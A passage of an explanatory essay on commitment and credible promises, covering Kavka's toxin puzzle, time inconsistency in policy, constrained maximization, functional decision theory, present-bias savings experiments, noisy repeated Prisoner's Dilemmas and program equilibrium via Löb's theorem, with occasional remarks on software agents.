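Commitment devices would solve the problem. Kavka suggests that the contestant could hire a hitman to kill them if they don't drink, or agree to give all their assets to their least favourite political party in that case. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. The contestant has only willpower, and Kavka thinks that relying on it will fail or at least be extremely difficult. In his view, intentions rest on reasons for acting, much as beliefs rest on evidence, and the prize gives the contestant a strong reason to intend to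 drink but no reason to drink.

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, describes continuing disagreement among philosophers about which limits on intention the toxin puzzle reveals. Kavka allows for one exception, which is that a promise to oneself could help "those strange people who take pride in never releasing oneself" from such promises. These people have plan consistency and value it for its own sake.

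### A government that never changes its mind

Even a benevolent planner can have this problem. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) considers a government with a fixed goal that everyone shares. Suppose everyone agrees that an empty flood plain is worth 10 to society, houses behind dams are worth 4, and unprotected houses are worth 0. The government announces that it will never build dams there. Families who would like to live by the river know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer 4 to 0. So they build houses, the government builds the dams, and society gets 4 instead of 10.

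Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and falls by one point for each point of unexpected inflation. Suppose total harm is the square of inflation plus four times unemployment.

| | Government delivers 0% inflation | Government delivers 2% inflation |
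|---|---|---|
| **People expect 0%** | 20 | 16 |
| **People expect 2%** | 28 | 24 |

The government does less harm by delivering 2% inflation, whatever people expect. People understand this and expect 2%, so unemployment stays at 5% and the harm is 24. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, the harm would be 20.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if each decision is the best one given past decisions and the government will choose the same way in the future. In their examples, the consistent policy leads to the worse outcome. They say this "is not due to myopia", because the government takes the whole future into account. But by the time it acts, the public has already formed its expectations, so the government can no longer influence them.

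Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*. The name is confusing here because the inconsistency is in the government's best plan, not in its preferences. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even among identical households with identical tastes. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), central bank reforms in many countries from the early 1990s had their roots in Kydland and Prescott's research on this problem. The reforms changed institutions because the policymakers' preferences had not been at fault.

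### Constrained maximization

Several philosophers have replied that a properly rational agent would keep its word without any institution. The best-known attempt, David Gauthier's 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, describes a *constrained maximizer*, an agent that keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others disposed to do the same and maximizes in the ordinary way with everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that such agents can gain each other's trust. Two of them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The constraint adds promise consistency to preference coherence, but only towards partners of the same kind.

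These partners have to recognize each other. Suppose Column correctly predicts whether Row will keep its promise with probability *a*, and cooperates only when it expects Row to keep it. A Row that keeps promises gets 3 when Column is right and 1 when Column is wrong, for an average of 1 + 2*a*. A Row that breaks them gets 1 when Column is right and 5 when Column is wrong, for an average of 5 − 4*a*. Keeping promises is the better policy when *a* is above two thirds. At 90% accuracy, Row averages 2.8 points by keeping promises and 1.4 by breaking them, but at 60% it averages 2.2 and 2.6. Ordinary bargains need more accurate predictions than the hitchhiker's driver did, whose predictions could be little better than chance because the hitchhiker had so much to lose.

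Parfit notes that when others are poor judges, it may be best to look trustworthy while secretly remaining never self-denying. His deeper objection, which applies even if nobody can deceive anyone, is that it may be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In a case called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", a robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man expects the robber to kill them all whether or not he gives in, so he takes a drug that makes him briefly insane and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats are now useless, and the robber's best option is to flee. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though his ravings under its influence are irrational.

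Parfit (2001) uses this point against Gauthier in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Two people live on a desert island, and one keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The victim makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which is his best hope of staying free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The victim knows the bomber will do it if he refuses. On Gauthier's early view, it is still rational for the victim to refuse to hand over the coconut and die, because the disposition to ignore threats was worth having. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his theory.

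Gauthier (1994) makes this revision in *Assure and Threaten*. As MacIntosh (2022) summarizes it, acting on an intention is never rational if the agent expects to end up worse off than if it had never formed the intention. This gives sensible answers in most of the cases above. The hitchhiker should pay, since being home and $1,000 poorer is better than being stranded. The toxin drinker should drink, since a day's illness with a million dollars is better than neither. The islander should hand over the coconut.

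But the revised rule has trouble with risk. Suppose two farmers promise to help rebuild each other's barn after a fire. Both gain from the agreement when they make it. If only one barn burns, the other farmer has to help and gets nothing back, so keeping the promise leaves that farmer worse off than never having agreed. Finkelstein, a legal philosopher, argues that Gauthier's approach has this difficulty with any assurance that carries risk, and considers counting the chance of a benefit as a benefit. The farmer who helped would then have received something, the chance of being helped. Without a repair like this, the rule fails for insurance and many other contracts whose results depend on luck.

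In 2013, Gauthier moved further from maximizing and described rational agents as cooperators who look for outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Such agents would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But this redefines rationality and gives an ordinary maximizer no new reason to keep a promise.

### Resolute choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes cases in which each choice in a series seems well suited to an agent's concerns, but the series as a whole serves them badly. In such cases, a *sophisticated* chooser uses backward induction to predict what it will do later, and considers only the plans it would carry out. If Kavka's billionaire allowed commitment devices, this chooser would pay for one. The actual contract rules them out, so the chooser gives up on the million. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan with the best overall result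 and then carries it out because that was the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen set out this view in a 1990 book that Gauthier called groundbreaking.

Resolute choice adds plan consistency to preference coherence, which directly lowers the cost of binding oneself. A resolute chooser saves the $10,000 it would otherwise pay the hitman. If the plan is private, such as a plan to stop bidding at $500, nobody else needs to know that the agent is resolute. If the plan is a promise, the other party does need to know, and a stranger in the desert can't learn this from the agent's word alone.

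It is less clear why the agent should go through with the plan when the time comes. On the afternoon when it is due to drink the toxin, it prefers to stay well. If it drinks because it has come to value sticking to plans, it has a preference that Kavka left out, and it is doing what best satisfies its preferences, as usual. If its preferences are the same as before, it is acting against them. A defender can reply that resolute agents get richer, but Parfit's drug shows that a profitable disposition can lead to irrational acts. A sensible agent also abandons some plans when it learns something new, so a partner has to know which news would count as a reason to stop.

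### Functional and updateless decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares still have the agent maximize expected utility, but they change what it compares. An agent using *causal decision theory* compares the effects of its possible acts. One using *evidential decision theory* chooses the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. A hitchhiker who follows either theory won't pay after reaching the city, because the ride is over. An agent using *functional decision theory* treats its choice as the output of a fixed procedure and chooses the output that would have the best results, counting every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure.

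Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who reason in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The causal agent reasons that its choice can't affect its twin's, so it defects, and both receive $1,000. The functional agent reasons that its twin will reach the same conclusion it does, so it cooperates, and both receive $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the pair to two working calculators far apart, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other.

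The hitchhiker's driver resembles the twin, because her prediction depends on what the hitchhiker's procedure outputs in the city. She probably offered the lift if the output is to pay, and probably drove on otherwise. The functional agent therefore expects to lose $10,990 if it pays and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it pays even after it has arrived. An agent using *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, also pays, but for a slightly different reason. It follows whichever policy looked best before it observed anything, where a policy states what to do after each possible observation.

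None of this requires the agent to want anything different. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that causal and functional agents both fit the same general theorem about expected utility, and differ only in how they imagine the results of choosing otherwise. So two agents with identical, coherent preferences could treat the driver in opposite ways. A partner can't learn which of the two a model resembles from a test that finds a consistent utility function in it.

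For a functional agent's promise to be reliable, the partner must also be able to predict whether the agent will keep it. If the driver gave lifts to everyone, or decided by tossing a coin, the agent would keep the $1,000, so a gullible partner gets no protection. Making this prediction may not require unusual skill. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) compares modelling another agent's decision procedure to judging it by its reputation.

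Causal decision theorists object that paying the driver once in the city achieves nothing, and that these puzzles reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that causal decision theory undermines itself, because agents who follow it should stop using it before they face future dilemmas of this kind. Some causal decision theorists accept this and don't consider it a flaw. Both sides therefore agree that an agent benefits from becoming one that pays the driver, which matters for software that can modify itself.

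A more damaging problem for commitment is that Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out which facts would be different if a procedure had a different output. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The desert story specifies that the driver's decision depends on the hitchhiker's procedure. But in a real deal, an agent might conclude after being paid that its partner would have trusted it anyway, so it is free to cheat.

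### Passions that people can see

Emotions are natural counterparts to Parfit's drug. The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in a 1987 essay, and Robert Frank, in the 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*, argued that emotions can guarantee promises and threats because they override calculation. Schelling had already noted that being visibly unable to act rationally can help in bargaining. A shopkeeper with a famous temper might really start the price war, even if he loses 3 points by doing so, so the rival stays away. Guilt works the same way for promises. If guilt takes 3 points from Row when it breaks its word, defecting brings it 2 points instead of 5, and Row prefers to cooperate.

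The emotion has to be visible and hard to fake. Parfit's hitchhiker is left stranded because he blushes when he makes a promise he won't keep. An honest hitchhiker who was just as prone to blush when lying would get a ride home, because the driver would notice that he wasn't blushing. Frank expected some cheats to survive, because people stop checking when almost everyone is honest. Imitators then do well until checking becomes worthwhile again. A language model's written remorse is no substitute for a blush, because the model can produce it without effort.

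Passions can also cause unintended harm. Parfit's drugged man might hurt his own children before the police arrive, and an angry shopkeeper might start a price war over a misunderstanding.

It is debatable whether an emotional agent is less coherent. Its choices can still fit a single utility function if guilt is something it wants to avoid, but they may not if guilt overrides what it wants. The other party doesn't need to settle this question as long as it can see the guilt and predict its effect.

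### Which kinds of coherence bear on promises

Preference coherence alone can make an agent's promises less credible. If Row has a fixed utility function that counts only its own points, and Column knows this, the probability *p* that Row keeps its promise is zero, and both players get 1 point. If a muddled Row instead keeps 40% of its promises for no particular reason, Column cooperates, because 40% is above the one third it needs. The muddled Row then averages 4.2 points, compared with 1 for the coherent Row.

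Time consistency removes some causes of broken promises, such as present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever comes soonest. But it doesn't remove the temptation for the hitchhiker or the government, because they are tempted to break their promises even though their preferences never change.

Plan consistency addresses that temptation. If Row always carries out its plans and promises only what it plans to do, it also has promise consistency. Once Column knows this, *p* rises to 1 and both get 3 points. Run-to-run consistency can help Column learn this, because it makes Row's past behaviour a better guide to what Row will do next, but it helps just as much in identifying a Row that always cheats. These arguments don't depend on unity. They apply equally to a lone hitchhiker and to a government of many people, provided that each acts on a single ranking.

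## How much harder is commitment for an agent that is inconsistent over time or between runs?

The hitchhiker and the flood-plain government wanted the same things throughout and still could not commit. An agent whose preferences shift as a payment comes near, or whose behaviour varies from run to run, faces the same difficulties and others besides. It may break a promise that it still wanted to keep the day before, or break one by accident. Economists have studied shifting preferences in people for decades, mostly by offering them ways to restrict their own later choices. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma allows both problems to be compared on one scale.

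### Strotz's problem

In the mid-1950s the economist Robert Strotz asked how someone should act if they know that their future behaviour may undo their present plans. The answer, as Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008) summarize it in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, is to act like the sophisticated chooser in the previous section, who picks "the best plan among those he will actually follow".

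Economists now usually describe such people with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which has two factors, β and δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff received now counts in full, and one received *t* periods from now is multiplied by βδ^*t*. The factor δ measures ordinary patience, while β reduces the weight of all later payoffs by the same proportion, so a β below 1 means present bias. With β = 1, the agent discounts exponentially and is time-consistent. The curve resembles the fruit buyer's hyperbolic one, but the inconsistency comes entirely from the extra discount between now and the next period, which makes the mathematics much easier.

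Suppose that going to the gym takes 8 units of effort on the day and brings 9 units of health later, with δ = 1 and β = 0.7. On Monday, the agent values a Tuesday visit at 0.7 × (9 − 8) = 0.7, so it plans to go. On Tuesday, the effort counts in full, so the agent values the visit at 0.7 × 9 − 8 = −1.7 and stays at home. An immediate fine of 2 for staying at home would get it to go.

Whether the agent arranges such a fine depends on how well it predicts its own β. A *sophisticated* agent foresees the −1.7 and picks a fine large enough to outweigh it. A *naive* agent believes that its β will be 1 by tomorrow, so it expects the visit to look worth +1 and sees no need for a fine. A *partially naive* agent knows it has a problem but underestimates it. If it thinks its β will be 0.85, it expects the visit to look worth −0.35 and may settle for a fine of 0.5. On Tuesday it would rather lose 0.5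 than 1.7, so it stays at home and pays the fine, which leaves it worse off than if it had arranged no fine.

### What people do when someone offers them a lock

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed a savings account with a rural bank in the Philippines (*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, 2006). Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or savings total they had chosen, and the account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings among everyone who received the offer had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, although this came to only 411 pesos, or about $8. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were more likely to open an account, as the theory predicts. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant.

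The bank would release locked money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, if the client brought documents. Ashraf and colleagues also point out that a client with a target amount could get around the lock by borrowing the missing sum from a friend for five minutes and then withdrawing everything, though they found no sign that anyone did.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank on a harder problem, quitting smoking. Smokers put money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money to those who passed and gave the deposits of those who failed to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up. Being offered the account raised the chance of passing the test by about 3 percentage points, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months, when no money was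 at stake. That is a large effect for a smoking treatment. But 66% of those who signed up failed the test and lost their deposits.

*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) examined these failures among 913 people on low incomes in the same region of the Philippines. Half of them, chosen at random, were offered an account that committed them to regular deposits. Clients who missed deposits paid a penalty to charity, and each client chose the size of their own penalty. Of those offered the account, 27% accepted. By the date each person had set for their savings goal, the group offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos more than the control group, which had saved 27 pesos. Yet 55% of those who opened an account defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

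Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Bad luck could explain some defaults, but those should occur at different times. John argues that many clients had chosen penalties too small to hold them, like the partially naive gym-goer. Evidence on self-knowledge supports this. For a given degree of time inconsistency, people who were more aware of their temptations were less likely to open the account, and those who did open it chose higher penalties and defaulted less. The measure of awareness is indirect because it combines survey answers about temptation with observed choices.

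### Why demand is low, and why it can mislead

There is very little market for commitment devices, although there should be one if present bias is common. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, explains this with a model of a single task that an agent keeps putting off. The task takes an hour, which costs the agent between $0 and $40 depending on what else it has to do that day, with an average of $20. Each day of delay costs another $5. The agent has a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.7, knows this, and can commit for free to doing the task on the first day.

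The agent refuses the deadline. Solving the model with these figures shows that, without it, the agent does the task on the first day that the task costs less than about $14.70, and expects to lose about $16 in total, including losses from delay. With the deadline, it would lose $20 on average, because the task may be expensive on the first day. A time-consistent agent without a deadline would act at any cost below $20 and expect to lose $15 in total. Present bias therefore costs this agent only about $1, while the deadline would take away flexibility worth far more.

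In other settings the deadline is attractive, for instance when the cost of the task hardly varies, but a set-up price of $5 makes it unattractive in most of them. When costs are nearly fixed, a price of $3.53 is enough to deter an agent that believes its β is 0.85. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" that needs special conditions, and adds that there might still be demand for free or almost free devices. Software that writes and enforces contracts could lower the set-up price, but it would not reduce the value of the flexibility that the agent gives up.

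Some people who accept a binding commitment may not understand what they are choosing. In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2019), Carrera, Royer and colleagues asked 1,248 members of an American gym to choose between $80 outright and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. A person without a self-control problem has no reason to take the conditional offer, but 49% took it. They then offered members $80 only if they came *fewer* than 12 times. Few people need help staying away from the gym, but between 27% and 34% accepted offers of this kind, depending on the number of visits specified. According to a later summary by Carrera and colleagues, about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

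Whether people accepted a contract was almost unrelated to how present-biased they were or thought they were. On average, their behaviour implied a β of 0.55 and their forecasts a β of 0.84. Fewer members accepted the contracts to go more when the researchers showed them their past attendance and told them that people at this gym tend to overestimate their visits. Carrera and colleagues infer that many choices were errors in evaluating the offer. The contracts did increase attendance, since members randomly given the 12-visit incentive made 3.5 more visits. But the researchers estimate that people who chose these contracts were each $8 to $19 worse off overall.

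A partner who sees an agent adopt a lock should therefore not conclude that the lock suits the agent. In John's data, the size of the penalty was more informative than the decision to have one. A partner also cannot count on the agents that most need locks to ask for them, because naive agents prefer to stay free, so someone else may have to impose the constraint. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) gives the example of factory discipline, where workers give up control of their labour for a fixed part of each day in return for a wage. An employer who cares about its reputation may provide discipline that its workers would not have chosen for themselves, and the company that runs a software agent could do the same for the agent.

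### A lock on oneself and a guarantee to a partner

These experiments study people trying to bind their own later selves, which they can do even in complete secrecy. In mutual commitment, the problem is to convince someone else, so a guarantee works only if the partner can see it.

One device can both bind an agent's later self and reassure other people. In lecture slides, Laibson (2018) gives the example of promising three colleagues $1,000 each if a draft is not finished by 11:59 p.m. on Friday. In the slides' model of such a task, the agent wants its later self to put in an effort of 1, but that self puts in only β, or 0.7. If the colleagues are waiting for the draft, the pledge binds the writer and reassures them because they know about it, the writer can't withdraw it alone, and it covers the work they care about. A contract to visit the gym would not reassure them, because it doesn't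 cover the draft. The pledge could still fail if the colleagues were too kind to collect the money.

Locks can also affect other people without reassuring them. In *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a further evaluation of the Philippine account, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin found that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on durable goods such as sewing machines when the bank offered them the account. A likely reason is that a husband cannot press his wife for money that the bank will not release. The account would then help her refuse, as the bet helped Schelling's house buyer. Some of the demand for such accounts may therefore have little to do with self-control, a possibility that Giné and colleagues also raise.

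A guarantee designed for a partner can also restrain the agent's later self, but a delayed penalty must be larger to work. An immediate fine of just over 2 points is enough to keep Row from defecting, whatever its β. If a court collects the fine a period later, Row counts it at β times its size, so with δ = 1 the fine must exceed 2/β. That threshold is about 2.9 at β = 0.7. At β = 0.5 it is 4, so an agent with this much present bias must put up twice the deposit of a time-consistent one to be equally credible.

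### How patient must a promise-keeper be?

Without a court, the partner's future behaviour has to deter defection in place of the fine. Suppose Row and Column play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with no known end. Both cooperate until one defects, and then both defect for ever. Here δ reflects both patience and the chance of another round.

Call the payoff for defecting against a cooperator *T*, for mutual cooperation *R* and for mutual defection *P*. These were 5, 3 and 1. Cooperating brings *R* now and in every later round, while defecting brings *T* now and *P* ever after. An agent with present bias β cooperates if

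$$R+\frac{\beta\delta R}{1-\delta}\;\ge\;T+\frac{\beta\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

Collecting terms gives βδ(*R* − *P*) ≥ (1 − δ)(*T* − *R*), and solving for δ gives

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{T-R}{(T-R)+\beta(R-P)}$$

With the standard payoffs, this threshold is 1/(1 + β). A time-consistent agent (β = 1) needs a δ of at least 0.50, which matches the 50% chance of another round found earlier. The threshold rises to 0.59 at β = 0.7 and to 0.67 at β = 0.5. So even strong present bias only makes cooperation harder, not impossible, and a longer relationship can make up for it.

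Between the two thresholds, the agent faces the problem Strotz described. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.6, defecting now gains 2 points and loses 0.5 × 0.6/0.4 × 2 = 1.5 in discounted future payoffs, so the agent defects. But when it considers a later round, β applies to both the gain and the loss and cancels out. The loss from defecting is then 3 against a gain of 2, so the agent wants its later selves to cooperate. If it could bind them from the next round on, it would gain 1.5 points in today's terms, and binding them would also reassure its partner. Below a δ of 0.50, the agent doesn't want to cooperate even in later rounds, so self-control wouldn't help and only an outside guarantee would work.

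Chade and colleagues studied repeated games in general between present-biased players. They combine the two factors into an effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ), which in this game must be at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), or one half, the same condition as above. At β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, the effective factor is 0.86. They prove that time-consistent players with a discount factor of 0.86 can sustain every payoff that these present-biased players can, and perhaps others.

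In the Prisoner's Dilemma, raising either β or δ never shrinks the set of payoffs that the players can sustain. Chade and colleagues found that this does not hold in some other games. In one of their examples, raising β from 0.52 to 0.57 lifts the lowest payoff that one player can get in equilibrium from 0.100 to 0.104. Reducing present bias in this example rules out some of the harsher outcomes, which slightly weakens the threats that the players can make.

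Another of their results is that repeated play can help a present-biased person keep to a plan. Acting alone, such a person often plans one thing and does another. In a repeated game, the other players can respond to any departure from the plan with the worst continuation available, and the person's present and future selves then agree that the plan is best. At β = 0.5 and δ = 0.7, for example, the agent wants to cooperate both today and tomorrow, because its partner's readiness to retaliate serves as a commitment device. This depends on the partner seeing every move and on both being patient enough for the plan to hold.

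Very patient players avoid most of the problem. *Folk theorems* show, roughly, that patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. Chade and colleagues note that a version still holds under quasi-hyperbolic discounting. *Folk Theorems for Present-Biased Players*, by Bernergård, extends two of the standard theorems to a wider family of present-biased players.

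It is unclear what β an artificial agent would have in such a game. The hyperbolic curves were fitted to language models' choices between payments months apart, while software agents might play a thousand rounds in a minute. If an agent treats the whole minute as "now", its present bias has no effect within that minute.

### Random slips

Run-to-run inconsistency can make an agent break a promise even when it is patient and wants to keep it. Suppose each player who means to cooperate defects by accident with probability ε in each round, independently of the other. The partner sees the defection but not the reason, and both players then defect forever as punishment. For now, assume also that no player who means to defect ever cooperates by accident, either before or during the punishment.

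While both are trying to cooperate, Row's average payoff per round is 3(1 − ε)² + 5ε(1 − ε) + ε², which simplifies to 3 − ε − ε². The middle term is there because Row's own slips bring it 5 points when Column cooperates. Cooperation survives the round with probability (1 − ε)². Let *G* be Row's total gain over mutual defection, which pays 1 per round. Then *G* = 2 − ε − ε² + δ(1 − ε)²*G*, so

$$G=\frac{2-\varepsilon-\varepsilon^2}{1-\delta(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

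Defecting on purpose brings 4 points more than mutual defection if Column cooperates and nothing extra if Column slips, an average of 4(1 − ε), and no gain later. A time-consistent Row therefore cooperates if *G* ≥ 4(1 − ε). Since 2 − ε − ε² equals (1 − ε)(2 + ε), this reduces to

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{2-\varepsilon}{4(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

At ε = 0 this gives 0.50 again. Above a slip rate of about 36%, the right-hand side exceeds 1, so no amount of patience is enough. The table gives the lowest δ at which cooperation holds when present bias is added to the calculation.

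| Slip rate ε | β = 1 | β = 0.7 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| **0.05** | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| **0.1** | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| **0.2** | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

By this measure, a 10% slip rate is about as bad as a β of 0.7. But once the agents are above the threshold, slips reduce their gains far more than present bias does. At δ = 0.9, two agents with strong present bias that never slip cooperate in every round, and each gains 20 points over mutual defection. Two time-consistent agents that each slip 10% of the time gain only about 7 points each, because at least one of them slips in 19% of rounds, which ends cooperation after about five rounds on average. Even a 1% slip rate reduces the gain to 17 points.

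Some of the assumptions matter more than others. Letting deliberate defectors cooperate by accident leaves the threshold unchanged, because intending to cooperate and intending to defect then lead to the same two acts with their probabilities swapped. But if each punisher cooperates by accident 10% of the time, mutual punishment yields 1.29 per round instead of 1, and the threshold at ε = 0.1 rises from 0.59 to 0.64. The results also assume that agents slip independently. Two copies of one model might slip in the same rounds, and if they always did, the gain at δ = 0.9 would be 9.5 instead of 7.

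In a single deal, a 10% slip rate reduces Column's gain from Row's promise by only 0.3 points, from 2 to 1.7. Most of the loss in the repeated game comes from the punishment.

### What forgiveness recovers

If both players return to cooperation after a fixed number of rounds, they lose less to each accident, but the penalty must be heavy enough to deter deliberate cheating. The following table compares several responses at δ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and β = 1. It shows the gain over mutual defection when nobody cheats deliberately, assuming that nobody slips while the players carry out the response.

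| Response to a defection | Gain | Would deliberate cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect for ever | 7.0 | No |
| Both defect for two rounds | 14.3 | No |
| Both defect for one round | 16.1 | Yes |
| The offender cooperates for one round while the other defects | 18.4 | No |
| None | 18.9 | Yes |

Two rounds of mutual defection are enough punishment, and they double the gain. It works even better for the offender to make amends by accepting a payoff of 0 for one round while its partner gets 5, because the penalty then falls on the player who slipped and wastes little. If both slip in the same round, they carry on. Making amends recovers more than 11 of the 13 points that permanent punishment lost.

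Present bias now reduces the players' gains even above the threshold, because a biased agent needs a longer punishment. At β = 0.7 the players must defect for three rounds after each slip, and at β = 0.5 for six. Their gains, measured without the bias, fall to 12.9 and 10.5. One round of amends is also slightly too mild at β = 0.7. Time consistency therefore lets players forgive a slip sooner and lose less, a benefit that neither threshold formula includes.

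Research on less idealized versions of the game supports the same conclusion. *Tit for tat*, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, does badly when players make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two such players take turns defecting until another mistake breaks the pattern. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* compares three remedies, using tournaments, simulated evolution and theory. A generous player leaves some defections unpunished. A contrite player accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. *Pavlov* changes its choice whenever its last payoff was low. Generosity worked very well against players that had not adapted to mistakes, while contrition restored cooperation faster among players that had.

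People learn some of this for themselves. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had subjects play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which their intended moves were sometimes reversed. Where the payoffs made cooperation sustainable, successful subjects did not retaliate for a first defection, and many tried to return to cooperation after punishing. But subjects varied widely in how they played, which suggests that they had not fully learned what to expect from each other.

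In an experiment led by Rand and Fudenberg, moves again went wrong at random, but players could see what the other had intended. Cooperation rose to about the level in games without errors, and most subjects responded only to intentions. Subjects could also use simpler strategies that tracked less of the past. An unreliable agent can therefore be a good partner if others can tell its errors from its choices. For software, that would mean letting others see something of how it decides.

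## How can programs that read each other's code bind themselves?

Anyone who has a program's source code can read the instructions it will follow. Suppose Row and Column play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma through programs that can read each other before acting. A player can then submit a program that commits to cooperating if the other will. This is the commitment the game calls for, and it needs no court, deposit or future dealings to back it.

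### The program game

In a *program game*, the two players of an ordinary game simultaneously submit programs instead of choosing moves. A computer runs each program with the other's source code as input, and the moves the programs output determine the payoffs. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by replacing only its own. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's move stays the same if Row switches from cooperating to defecting, but in the program game, Column's program can output a different move when Row's program changes, because it takes Row's code as input.

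The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had shown in the 1980s that programs could cooperate in games where they read each other's code, and Ariel Rubinstein had described such games in 1998, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022).

Conditional commitments can easily fail to determine a single outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's move, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of moves does. Kalai and colleagues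 avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment rather than on the resulting move. The corresponding problem for programs is that they may never finish running. The rules can ban programs that might not finish, or count a failure to finish as defection.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

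An extra space is enough to break the equilibrium. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone from a different community writing a slightly different version of the program. The two versions defect against each other, although both programmers had the same idea and wanted to cooperate. The players must therefore agree on the exact text. That is easy if one can send the other a file beforehand, but agents built separately by different companies are unlikely to match by chance.

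### Cooperating on proof

A sturdier program responds to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Its names include FairBot and DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"). *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) developed a general theory of such programs.

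DUPOC defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate, and cooperates with one that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof. Two DUPOCs also cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the search seems certain to go round in circles until it runs out, and then both would defect. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports putting the question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, about 95% of whom predicted defection after discussing it for five minutes.

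The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *P* be any statement, and write □*P* for "*P* has a proof". Löb's theorem applies to proof systems that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about their own proofs:

$$\text{if the system proves } \Box P \rightarrow P, \text{ then it proves } P.$$

By Löb's theorem, if the system can prove that *P* is true whenever *P* has a proof, then it can prove *P*. A system free of contradictions therefore cannot prove this link between proof and truth for every statement, even though proofs are supposed to establish truths. For example, if it could prove that "1 = 2" is true whenever it has a proof, it would also prove that 1 = 2. It follows that such a system cannot prove that it is free of contradictions, which is one of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

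The condition does hold when *P* is "both programs cooperate". If *P* had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. The system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem it can then prove *P*, so each program finds a proof and cooperates.

Critch and colleagues outline how the proof of the theorem runs in this case:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence, Ψ, that refers to itself and means "if this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate".
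2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The system can then prove Ψ, and by checking that proof it can also prove that Ψ has one. Together, these two results give a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. Each program cooperates when it finds such a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is exactly what Ψ states, so the argument so far is a proof of Ψ.
4. Ψ therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

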